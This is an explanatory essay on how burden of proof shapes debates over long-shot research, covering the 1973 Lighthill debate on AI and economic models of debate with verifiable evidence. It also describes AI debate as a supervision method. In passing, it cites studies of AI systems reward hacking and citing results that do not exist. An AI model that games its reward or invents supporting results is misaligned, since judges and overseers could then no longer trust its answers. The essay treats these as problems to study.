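# Why debate favors claims backed by near-term checkable evidence

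## The long-shot proposal, the skeptic and the judge

Research funders, laboratory heads and individual scientists regularly have to choose between projects before any results exist. They often make this choice through an argument. A proponent defends a long shot, a research direction that will probably fail but would be very valuable if it succeeded. A skeptic opposes it and asks for evidence. A judge, who may be one person, a committee or an AI model, hears both and decides.

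The skeptic tends to have the easier job. Supporters of a modest project can usually point to checkable evidence, meaning evidence the judge can verify before deciding, such as a prototype or earlier results. A long shot has little of this, because most of the evidence for it would come only from the work its proponent wants funded. This lack of evidence may be a good reason to reject the proposal, or it may only reflect when the evidence would arrive. Telling the two apart takes some vocabulary from law and philosophy, and a little arithmetic.

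The same three roles appear in AI debate, a method of supervising AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, usually a human or a smaller model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* for questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which one wins. The method rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Theorists have since looked for rules under which a limited judge provably reaches the right answer, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues that work. Recent experiments are encouraging for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people's accuracy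 on claims about little-known technologies rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, while AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings.

Every claim in that experiment had a known answer, so the researchers could mark the judges right or wrong, but research directions have no known answers to check against. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, treats setting research directions as the paradigm case of a task that nobody can verify, because a choice of what to work on next has no test comparable to seeing whether code runs. Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, the outcome of a long shot is unknown until after the judge has decided, and it may never be known if the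 judge says no.

### Will it succeed, or is it worth trying?

The proponent and the skeptic are often answering different questions. The skeptic's claim that a proposal will probably fail is a prediction, and it can be true even if the proponent is right that the proposal is worth trying.

In 1977 Larry Laudan drew what is now a standard distinction in the philosophy of science between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, surveys the discussion that followed and gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when much of the research favored stomach acid. A doctor at the time had good reason not to accept the theory, but also good reason to want someone to test it. Marshall and Warren turned out to be right, but the distinction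 would hold even if they had been wrong.

Science would stall without this kind of pursuit, because new theories nearly always have less support than the ones they challenge. If scientists worked only on well-supported ideas, no new idea could ever gather support. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this point against anyone who wants a guarantee before the research starts, since only the research could provide one. Taken alone, this argument would justify any proposal. Fischer answers that a judge can also consider whether a proposal rests on a close analogy with something well understood or comes with a definite experimental method. Both bear on whether anyone will learn something by working on the idea, though neither makes it true.

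Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, argue in economic terms that whether an idea deserves pursuit depends on how valuable its possible outcomes are, how likely the work is to reach them, and what the work will cost. The skeptic usually cites the chance of success, which is only one of these factors. Duerr and Fischer also argue against treating pursuit as acceptance by a lower standard. Someone who proposes pursuing an idea doesn't need to show that it is true, but does need to say what success would be worth and what the attempt will cost. Someone defending a theory as true doesn't have to address either. Duerr and Fischer also distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is a better use of the same resources than the alternatives. The answers can differ, as we will see from the numbers below.

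### Burden of proof and the default verdict

The burden of proof determines who loses when a judge ends a debate undecided. It is the duty to supply evidence or argument, or lose for lack of it. Lawyers divide it into a burden of production and a burden of persuasion. Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, define the burden of production as the need to present enough evidence to establish a claim if nobody answers it. The burden of persuasion is the need to present an argument that prevails over the counterarguments by the margin the standard of proof requires. The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial of the kind Calegari and Sartor describe, the defendant has to produce some evidence of self-defence. Once she has, the prosecution has to persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence, and if doubt remains, she is acquitted.

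The default verdict, which the judge gives when neither side has shown enough, can matter a lot. Calegari and Sartor build a formal model in which each argument comes out accepted, rejected or undecided, and apply it to a malpractice case where nobody can establish whether a doctor followed the medical guidelines. On the arguments alone, her liability is undecided. She is liable because the law puts the burden of persuasion on her, and the same evidence would have cleared her if the burden had been on the patient.

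Research funding looks more like a case invented by the American jurist John Henry Wigmore, which *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses at length. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B wants M not to. M will invest only on learning that the property is profitable. B can win without saying a word, because M, left in doubt, keeps the money. Wigmore called A's predicament the risk of nonpersuasion. B is not entirely safe in silence, since B cannot tell how weak an argument might be enough to move M. Still, B only has to keep doubt alive, while A has to remove it. (What M should infer if A has little to show is a separate problem, with an economic theory of its own.)

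If a long shot replaces the property, A is the proponent, B the skeptic and M the judge. But the default comes from M's rule of investing only when convinced, not from the property. A foundation that had to spend its budget by December would need a different default, perhaps funding the project with the best record.

Designers of AI debates also write defaults into their protocols. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns training AI models on feedback from other AI models, includes instructions for a judge of mathematical solutions. The judge must mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced theorem without fully proving it. The rule is a sensible guard against the AI system citing results that do not exist, a risk noted in the instructions, but it also makes the judge reject correct solutions that rely on true theorems the system cannot fully prove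 in its answer.

### A steady project and a long shot

In an invented example, a judge can back one of two projects. The steady project, S, costs 1 unit, which could be a million dollars, and returns 2 with probability 0.9, so on average it is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8.

The long shot, L, has two stages. The first is a pilot that costs 1, and the second costs 5. With probability p = 0.1, the pilot shows a promising sign, in which case the second stage returns 100 with probability 0.5. Without the sign, the second stage returns nothing.

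The skeptic can attack L using only true statements. L pays off only if the sign appears and the second stage then works, a chance of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it has a 95% chance of yielding nothing. Funding it to completion costs 6 and brings in 0.05 × 100 = 5 on average, a loss of 1. S succeeds nine times in ten. A judge who heard only this would pick S as the prudent choice.

But nobody has to fund L to completion. The judge can pay for the pilot, look at the result, and stop if the sign does not appear. In the one case in ten where it does appear, going on is worth 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45. L is therefore worth

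−1 + 0.1 × 45 = 3.5,

which is more than four times the value of S. The chance of ending with nothing is still 95%. What has changed is the bill, since nine times in ten the judge now loses 1 instead of 6. The difference between 3.5 and −1 is L's option value, the extra worth a project has because one can stop or expand it after seeing early results. It comes to 4.5, which is the second-stage cost of 5 that the judge avoids 90% of the time.

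Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981) worked through a real case in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, which asked whether the US government should subsidize making liquid fuel from coal. They thought Washington should have been asking whether the fuels looked promising enough to investigate further, rather than whether to launch a crash program. Their simplest illustration also has two stages, costing K₁ and K₂, with an expected return of R. The first stage moves the estimate of that return up or down by σ, with equal probability. A funder who must commit to both stages at once should go ahead only if R > K₁ + K₂, but one who can stop after bad news should start if R + σ > 2K₁ + K₂. With L's figures, an expected return of 5 and costs of 1 and 5, the first funder should decline, while the second should start if σ exceeds 2. The paper's base case for coal assumed a $10 billion subsidy and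 an eventual industry producing a million barrels a day. On those figures, the program was worth continuing even if the fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, concluded that for a given average payoff and cost, wider uncertainty makes a tentative start more attractive, because the funder can pursue the good surprises and drop the bad ones. A skeptic will naturally cite the same uncertainty against the project. A seismic test can be worth buying even for an oil field that looks like a loss on average. This benefit depends on the funder actually stopping when the results are bad. A judge who suspects that a failed pilot will lead to a request for another pilot has reason to value L closer to −1 than to 3.5.

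Everything then turns on p. L beats S when −1 + 45p > 0.8, that is, when p exceeds 0.04.

| Chance p of a promising sign | L with the right to stop | L funded to completion | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.10 | −5.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | −4.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | −4.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 3.50 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

If p is 0.03, the skeptic is right. L would still be better than leaving the money idle, so it is worth pursuing in Duerr and Fischer's absolute sense, but S is the better use of it. (The comparison assumes a judge who cares only about averages, which suits a foundation with many grants better than a doctoral student with one thesis.)

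A proponent who gives L a 10% chance of success and a skeptic who gives it 3% agree that it will probably fail. They disagree about whether to fund it, and the judge can't check anything today that would show whose estimate is better. Even running the pilot would help little, because failure is 90% likely on the proponent's estimate and 97% likely on the skeptic's. A record of a hundred similar pilots would help, but a new direction has no such record. Expert opinion may not help either. Fischer reports that the philosopher Jamie Shaw reviewed studies comparing reviewers' scores with later success and found that the scores had some predictive power over less than five years and none over the long term.

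The size of the prize is also a guess, and the proponent has a strong incentive to guess high. If the prize is 50 instead of 100, the break-even value of p rises from 0.04 to 0.09, just below the proponent's own estimate.

### When one side should carry more

If nobody can check p, it matters a good deal who has to make the case. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) divides the burden differently from lawyers, into attitudinal and dialectical burdens. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to have enough evidence for one's view, and a dialectical burden is a requirement to provide that evidence in the discussion. An astronomer who mentions that the Earth is a slightly flattened sphere needs grounds for saying so, but does not have to give them each time.

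On their account, the requirement to possess evidence is heavier for one side only when someone has to act and one possible mistake would be worse than the other. They imagine a man who wants to clean the gutters but is unsure whether a ladder is safe. He should stay off it even if nobody has shown that it is unsafe, because a fall is much worse than a dirty gutter. Criminal courts also require more evidence from one side, the prosecution, to protect the legal rights of the accused. A driver at an unfamiliar fork in the road needs equally good evidence for left and right, because a wrong turn is equally bad in either direction. People who only want to know what is true also need equally good evidence for either answer. If the question is only whether L will succeed, then, neither side starts with an advantage.

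Funding L is an action, though, so the judge should weigh the loss from each possible mistake, and in the example these losses favor the proponent. Suppose the judge thinks that L is either sound, with p = 0.1, or hopeless, with p = 0. Choosing L when it is hopeless wastes the pilot and forgoes S, a loss of 1.8. Choosing S when L is sound forgoes 3.5 − 0.8 = 2.7. The judge should therefore back L if they are more than 40% confident that it is sound. That standard is lower than the balance of probabilities used in civil courts, and far lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ladder would be a fair comparison only if the judge had to commit all 6 at the outset, and then even certainty that p is 0.1 would not justify backing L.

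The proponent has less reason to object to speaking first. Aijaz and colleagues defend uneven dialectical burdens as efficient. Nobody has time to refute every improbable claim, so whoever makes one should say why it merits attention. People who hold evidence that others could inspect should also produce it, as taxpayers do with their income. Both reasons apply to most proponents of long shots, who know the idea better than anyone else in the debate and want to spend somebody else's money on it. A judge can fairly ask where the one-in-ten estimate comes from and what result would make them stop. This asks much less of them than proving that L will work, and Aijaz and colleagues note that it typically takes less evidence to call a hypothesis worth exploring than to call it true.

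On their account, the difficulty of getting evidence is part of a dialectical burden's weight, so even a fair standard can weigh more on one side than the other. They contrast a prosecutor who has a smoking gun with one who alleges a poison that takes 20 years to surface. Both have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the one with the gun will find it far easier, whether or not either defendant is guilty. The backers of S are like the prosecutor with the gun, because they can show the judge how similar projects turned out. The judge wants to decide this afternoon, long before L's proponent could have comparable evidence.

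## The Lighthill debate of 1973 on artificial intelligence

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for research on artificial intelligence but had no settled view of the field. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor of applied mathematics known for his work in fluid dynamics. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) gives his personal view as a layman after two months of reading and correspondence. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history that draws on Lighthill's papers, puts the work at thirty-nine days, for which he charged £491.40.

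The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from four other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). That June, in a televised BBC debate before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London, Lighthill defended the claim in the programme's title, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. His opponents were Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group at Edinburgh, John McCarthy of Stanford, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie before moving to Bristol. The audience had no grants to award, so the judgment that mattered was the council's, and Lighthill had finished his survey for it almost a year earlier.

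### How three categories set the burden of proof

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people with machines for particular purposes, such as reading print or translating documents. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system, so that researchers could compare the models with findings from biology and psychology. Category B, which he also called building robots, was the "bridge" between them. He used "robot" to mean a device or program that mimics some human ability without doing a useful job in a person's place. This category included hand-eye machines, puzzle solvers and chess programs. He thought AI was a coherent field only if someone could make a good case for B.

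Lighthill described B as "justified primarily by what it can feed into" the other two categories. A funder could judge automation by its cost and performance, and a brain model by experiment, but researchers in B had to show that they had helped the work in those other categories. McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, took this to mean that B had no other value. He replied that the scheme left out AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving for their own sake, whether in animals or machines. In his debate notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), he complained that Lighthill had not recognized this aim "even as a proposition to be refuted".

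In the previous section's numerical example, suppose that most of the long shot L's prize of 100 would be a better understanding of intelligence, and that a rule like this makes the judge count only the part that helps automation or brain science. If that part is worth less than 46, L is worth less than the steady project S, even if everyone accepts the proponent's 10% chance of a promising sign and the skeptic offers no evidence against L. If it is worth 10, the second stage only breaks even after a good pilot, so the money spent on the pilot is lost.

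The rule reflected Lighthill's view, which Agar argues he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a map very similar to Lighthill's in a 1964 study for the council. It was a dumbbell with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a question mark on the bridge between them. Michie put machine intelligence near the bridge at the automation end, while Lighthill made the bridge a category whose value had to be shown.

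In his reply, Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, tried to shift the burden of proof to Lighthill by redefining Lighthill's category B as basic research, which aims to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behavior and the principles behind them. Under that definition, Lighthill had to explain to the council why such a theory was not worth having, and Sutherland pointed out that he had not done so.

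Sutherland also suspected that, under these categories, other people got the credit for B's achievements. The best example is a program by Terry Winograd of MIT, which held a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, stacked them as instructed and queried ambiguous instructions. Lighthill admired it and agreed that one could properly call it a robot, but he placed its main contribution in category C, as psychology of language. He also expected the more useful robots of the future to merge into A or C. Counting B's successes in other categories would give B a poor record however well its research went.

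The boundaries between categories A, B and C were loose. Michie observed that in practice B meant any experimental programming without an obvious use in A or C, so chess went into B and a parcel-packing robot into A. McCarthy, however, thought Lighthill had put chess in A.

### Checkable results and unanswered questions

Lighthill could point to evidence the council could verify. Smith's Aviation had built an automatic landing system with classical control engineering and no AI, and the authorities had certified it after demanding proof that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. AI had no comparable success. Its programs recognized speech only within tiny vocabularies, and handwriting recognition seemed "completely out of reach". Machine translation had consumed enormous sums, and a US National Academy of Sciences review had concluded in 1966 that the spending had produced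 little.

McCarthy answered that the landing system had an easy version of the problem. Radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position, and somebody guaranteed that the runway was straight and clear. He said AI would be needed to land without radio on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it and that the machine had to tell apart from roads. This was a fair point, since success on a prepared runway is very little evidence that a machine could land on a dirt strip. But it gave the council nothing to check against Lighthill's failure rate, because McCarthy was describing a harder problem that nobody could yet solve.

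A few months before the debate, Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, explained why robots looked less impressive than they were. Most people play chess badly, so they can appreciate a grandmaster. But nobody is an amateur at finding their way around or putting things together by hand, because everyone has practiced since infancy. These skills feel easy, so people assume they are simple. A judge watching a robot fumble with blocks is therefore likely to underrate it.

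Michie had results to report. DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump, including its gasket and six screws, by touch alone. Lighthill had already praised DENDRAL, but he placed it in category A and credited its success to the chemical knowledge built into it. He expected assembly robots to end up in category A as well.

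In his notes for the debate, McCarthy gave the proponents a more modest task. He wrote that they should be able to refute Lighthill by showing that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments to answer them were worthwhile, and that some evidence of success would also help. In Laudan's terms, this is a case for pursuit rather than acceptance.

He took one example from chess. Lighthill had written that a chess program's skill lay in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, but experiments showed that programs usually lost because they had never examined the important line of play, and only occasionally because they had misjudged the position at the end of it. Work on chess had therefore corrected a plausible belief about problem solving that Lighthill, an intelligent outsider, still held.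 This finding was hardly trivial, but it was difficult to weigh against a certified landing system.

The notes also quote the Soviet computer scientist Kronrod, who called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, and include the question of whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. Geneticists study fruit flies because they breed quickly and cheaply, and AI researchers chose games and blocks for similar reasons. In his comment for the council, Michie compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that calling "building wind tunnels" the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight would overlook aerodynamics, which Lighthill, as a fluid dynamicist, could hardly deny. Michie conceded, however, that AI's equivalent of aerodynamics was still primitive.

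The proponents also cited programming techniques and languages that had come out of AI laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who largely agreed with Lighthill, doubted that AI deserved the credit for many of them. Sutherland had called it a recent insight that a program cannot finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning, but Needham had first met the idea sixteen years earlier, when it was no longer new. He concluded that side effects could not justify category B. Its defenders therefore had to argue for its main aim, where they had the fewest results to show.

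### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion. If a program solves problems by trying possibilities and has n choices at each step, there are nʳ possible sequences after r steps. With 30 choices, a reasonable figure for chess, four steps give 810,000 sequences and eight give about 656 billion. A computer a thousand times faster can look only about two steps further. Lighthill was right that this growth quickly cancels the benefit of faster machines if a program searches blindly. Early hopes of proving theorems by mechanical logic had failed for that reason.

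Michie called the combinatorial explosion AI researchers' "natural enemy", and McCarthy said the field had recognized it from the beginning. Researchers dealt with it by using knowledge to rule out most of the possibilities. Michie gave the example of a program that interprets drawings of solid blocks. Each line could represent an edge that sticks out, an edge that goes in, or an edge with only one of its surfaces in view, so a drawing has a huge number of possible labelings. But in simple scenes, only twelve arrangements of lines around a corner are physically possible, so the program can discard the rest.

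Lighthill accepted that such methods worked, but he objected that people had to supply the knowledge separately for each subject, so success with molecules or blocks gave little reason to expect a machine that could deal with everything. That was a good reading of the results up to then. He went further and predicted that combinatorial explosion would severely hinder any attempt to extend the methods of Winograd's program to a much wider world. He was largely right about those methods. The programs that can now converse on almost any subject were built by learning from vast quantities of text rather than by adding to Winograd's hand-written rules.

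Lighthill's only evidence that researchers would not find some other way around the combinatorial explosion was that they had not yet succeeded. Sutherland replied, correctly, that "one simply cannot know at this stage" how far or how soon they would get, but Lighthill only needed their success to be in doubt.

### Missed forecasts

Lighthill also pointed to the field's past predictions. Researchers who entered AI around 1950, and even around 1960, had hopes that were still far from fulfilled in 1972. Yet the predictions had not become more cautious. Scientists he described as able and respected had written to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested checking how earlier predictions had turned out before believing the new ones.

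Sutherland called the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. He was right about that, but the council also had to decide how far to trust the researchers' estimates of what would come next. When a judge cannot check an estimate, the record of the people making it may be the best evidence available. If a proponent gives L a 10% chance of a promising sign, and similar people's estimates have usually been three times too high, the judge should use about 3.3%, which is too low for L to beat S.

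McCarthy conceded a good deal of this. Every so often, he wrote, someone devised a general scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once given the relevant knowledge. Two of these schemes had led to published predictions of what computers would do by when, and the inventors "were mistaken". He asked future inventors to state their hopes more cautiously. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the fact without explaining what was learned. An AI newsletter printed the scores of computer chess tournaments as if the programs were human players, when researchers needed to know why a program had missed the right move. Outsiders can easily check scores, so researchers under pressure to show results have some incentive to produce them, even if the scores reveal little about the mechanisms being studied.

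Lighthill's treatment of the more distant future is harder to defend. He regarded speculation about anything after 2000 as too uncertain to justify "any present research decisions whatever". He also reported that those who had studied the work generally thought highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge were unrealistic in the twentieth century. That forecast held up well, but a funder who disregarded everything after 2000 would give the same value to a program that would succeed in 2010 and one that would never succeed.

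An ordinary discount for delay is less drastic but can produce the same result. If L's prize arrives in thirty years, a discount rate of 5% a year reduces it from 100 to about 23, well below the 46 at which L matches S. At 2%, the prize is still worth about 55, and L wins. A skeptic could reasonably have argued for the higher rate, but would have had to defend it.

### McCarthy's missing date and his bet with David Levy

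Lighthill thought chess was a good test of the rival views of AI's future. After twenty-five years of work and considerable investment by computer manufacturers, the best programs played at the level of an experienced amateur in an English county club. McCarthy replied that master-level play probably required a way to give programs the kind of general patterns that good players recognize. He did not "see how to set a date by which this problem must be solved" if the field as a whole was to avoid disappointment.

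It was an honest answer, since nobody can predict when someone will have a new idea. But it also gave the council no point at which to give up, and the option to stop is what makes a long shot like L worth starting.

McCarthy had already accepted a date for one prediction, about chess. In the same review he mentioned that he would lose a £250 bet if programs played no better by 1978. The bet was with David Levy, a Scottish international master whom Lighthill thanked for his help. In 1968 Levy had wagered that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years, and both McCarthy and Michie bet against him. McCarthy wrote in the review that he would be disappointed to lose, "though not extremely surprised".

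He lost the bet in 1978, when Levy played Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, in Toronto and won by 3½ points to 1½. Yet the program won one game and drew another against Levy, an international master, only a few years after Lighthill had found programs playing at county level. That improvement did not count toward the bet. In 1989 a later machine, Deep Thought, beat Levy in all four games of a match, and in 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

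McCarthy was right that computers would reach master level but wrong about when and how. Deep Blue relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions with special hardware, and had little of the general pattern recognition he thought was probably necessary. The bet's outcome in 1978 was useful evidence about McCarthy's sense of timing, but a judge who treated it as a verdict on computer chess would have abandoned the field too early. Several smaller predictions, such as the level programs would reach every two years, would have helped the judge more. People who argue over AI forecasts still have to agree on such predictions.

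### What the council did, and how far the report caused it

Lighthill made no costed recommendations, but he predicted that if category B kept failing, it would lose its prestige and eventually its funding, an unusual forecast in a document addressed to the funder. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. An overview published with the online text of Lighthill and colleagues says that British academics and the council lost confidence for almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, and the next attempt at a major program followed a council meeting in September 1982.

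The report may not deserve all the blame. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so his reputation may have lent weight to some doubts the council already held. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and according to Bushell the council was worried about the cost. The Edinburgh department was also quarreling over equipment and administration. Agar cites the sociologist James Fleck, who found that the department's publicity and light teaching load had made it enemies in other departments.

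Even Sutherland, the field's main defender in the council's symposium, was unimpressed by British work. He thought much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that spending a large sum such as £1 million at once would not be profitable. He proposed sending young researchers to the United States, buying a computer that could run American software, and supporting a few capable individuals for five to seven years. He disagreed with Lighthill about whether basic AI was worth pursuing, but that did not oblige him to approve the applications before the council.

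Lam (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, suggests how one opinion could have had so much influence. Lam, a former civil servant, had served on a government research board and a jury during the same period. In both, well-meaning people with no firm view sat in silence until somebody expressed a strong one, and the group then formed its judgment around that view. Lam thought Lighthill's report had worked this way, especially on the great majority who had never read it, and that its effect went well beyond what the text justified.

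The council's choice of adviser made this more likely. *Lighthill 17 years on end of a shotgun divorce*, a reply to Lam, contrasts that choice with the American decision to stop supporting machine translation in 1966, which followed a report from a committee of recognized specialists. The American researchers who lost their grants could at least be confident that nobody had taken the decision lightly. One reason to ask an outsider was that specialists have their own interests to protect. But an outsider with two months will find it much easier to collect missed forecasts than to judge whether an unfinished line of research is about to work.

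In 1990, Lam judged that Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. Machine translation had done better than Lighthill expected, but no system for recognizing continuous speech had reached the market, and handwriting recognition remained mostly unsolved. Lam acknowledged the objection that the report had partly fulfilled its own predictions by discouraging the work. Phones now do all three tasks routinely, so the same comparison today would favor the proponents.

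It is unclear whether the council should have paid for more category B research in 1973. The methods that eventually worked needed far more data and computing power than anyone could have bought at the time, and Michie estimated that the American effort was already at least twenty times the size of Britain's. More British funding might have brought results sooner, or it might have produced another decade of programs that worked only on blocks.

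## Economic models of debate in which only some arguments can be proved

Lighthill asked AI researchers for results and drew conclusions from how few they could show. Whether that was fair depends on why the results were missing. Economists have studied this kind of question since the early 1980s, using models in which people can hide the truth but cannot fake evidence. In *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, a survey of this work, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) give the example that people can prove they play the piano by performing a sonata, but can't prove that they don't play, since a good pianist can also bang on the keys. Similarly, one success proves that a research direction can work, but a lack of successes may mean either that it doesn't work or that nobody has had the chance to find out.

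### What silence reveals

Suppose several researchers each know how good their own project is, everyone knows they could prove it, and a judge pays each researcher what their project seems to be worth. The researcher with the best project will prove its quality, because otherwise the judge might confuse it with worse ones and pay less. The judge can then infer that anyone who stays silent has a worse project. This gives the researcher with the second-best project the same reason to prove its quality, and so on down to the worst project, whose quality the judge can infer from its owner's silence. Economists call this unraveling. A judge in this position should assume the worst that is consistent with whatever a party has shown.

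Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked what a second party adds. A judge who knows which facts matter and what the parties want, and who draws the skeptical inference, may need only one party. They found that competition can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain this condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. A proponent and a skeptic seem to meet this condition, because any fact about the project will help one of them.

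Unraveling can fail if the judge can only say yes or no. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that the owner of an excellent project may not mind if the judge confuses it with mediocre ones, as long as the judge approves them all. If the average project is worth funding, the judge can fund everyone who stays silent, so nobody gains by proving anything.

A more serious problem for long shots is that the judge may not know what evidence the parties have. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who has to decide how much a defendant should pay a plaintiff. As Glazer and Rubinstein summarize the model in *Debates and Decisions* (2001), each party may or may not learn, for each of several amounts, whether the correct payment is higher or lower. The parties can withhold this information but can't falsify it, and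 in equilibrium each reveals only what helps its own case. A party that says nothing about an amount may be hiding bad news or may never have found out. Shin concluded that unraveling "has no force" here. How the arbitrator should decide depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

A judge of a long shot needs a similar estimate. Suppose that a direction is good with a prior probability of 0.1, where "good" means that a pilot would show the promising sign. If it is good, it would already have produced proof with probability e, and the proponent would have shown it. If it is bad, it never produces proof. When the proponent has nothing to show, the probability that the direction is good falls to

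0.1 × (1 − e) / (1 − 0.1 × e).

In the running example, the steady project S is worth 0.8, and the long shot L is worth more than that if this probability is above 4%.

| Chance e that a good direction would have produced proof by now | Chance that it is good, given silence | Value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% | 3.30 |
| 0.50 | 5.3% | 1.37 |
| 0.625 | 4.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.1% | −0.51 |

The proponent has shown no evidence in either case, but the judge should reject L when e is 0.9 and fund it when e is 0.05. A skeptic who says "you have no results" therefore also needs to give a reason to think that a good direction would have had results by now. That reason is easy to give if experiments in the field are cheap and quick, but hard if the idea needs a machine that nobody has built.

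The skeptic's case improves as a direction gets older. If a good direction has a 5% chance of producing proof each year, e passes 0.625 in the twentieth year, and the judge should prefer S from then on. When Lighthill complained about hopes that dated from 1950, he was in effect claiming that e had become large by 1972. McCarthy replied that the hard problems needed ideas nobody had yet had, which amounted to claiming that e was still small, though neither of them estimated it.

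The judge also has to avoid counting the lack of results twice. If a proponent's estimate of 10% already allows for it, the judge shouldn't reduce the estimate again for the same reason.

### A debate over five aspects

Shin's arbitrator can hear everything the parties want to present, but Glazer and Rubinstein studied a judge who has time for only two arguments in total. The judge must choose between two outcomes, and the right choice depends on five aspects of the case. Each aspect favors one side, and the side favored by at least three should win. This gives 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and a mistake in any one is as bad as a mistake in any other. Both debaters know the state, but the judge doesn't. A debater makes an argument by proving that one aspect favors their side. Debaters can't lie or concede a point.

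The judge wants rules that lead to the wrong outcome in as few states as possible. Suppose only the proponent speaks. If proving any two aspects is enough to win, the judge makes ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two aspects favor the proponent. The judge can do better by putting aspects 1, 2 and 3 in one group and aspects 4 and 5 in another, and requiring two arguments from the same group. A proponent with at least three favorable aspects always has two in the same group, so a deserving proponent never loses. An undeserving one wins in four states, so the judge makes four mistakes, the fewest possible when only one side speaks.

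If both sides speak at once, with one argument each, the minimum number of mistakes is five. If the proponent speaks first and the skeptic then replies, the minimum is three, which the following rule achieves.

| The proponent proves aspect | The skeptic wins only by proving aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The rule works because a failure to reply is informative. A proponent who opens with aspect 1 wins whenever the skeptic can't prove aspect 2, which happens only if aspect 2 also favors the proponent. The judge therefore learns about two aspects from one argument by the proponent. Opening with aspect 2 tests three aspects. The proponent wins undeservedly when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, are favorable, and loses undeservedly when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 are favorable.

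Under this rule, the best judge considers what the skeptic could not prove as well as what each side proved. If the proponent proves aspect 1 and the skeptic proves aspect 3, the judge should infer that aspect 2 favors the proponent, because the skeptic would have proved aspect 2 if possible. The proponent then has a 75% chance of deserving to win, although a literal reader would call the debate a draw. If the skeptic replies with aspect 2 instead, the chance is only 20%. Only aspect 2 is therefore an effective reply to aspect 1, even though aspects 2 and 3 carry the same weight in the decision.

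Ordinary people seem to reason similarly. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had got worse in Bangkok, and the students had time to present good news from only one of Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78% of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. Nothing in the question made nearby cities more relevant, but a debater who answers bad news from Bangkok with good news from Cairo seems to be admitting that the news from Manila is bad.

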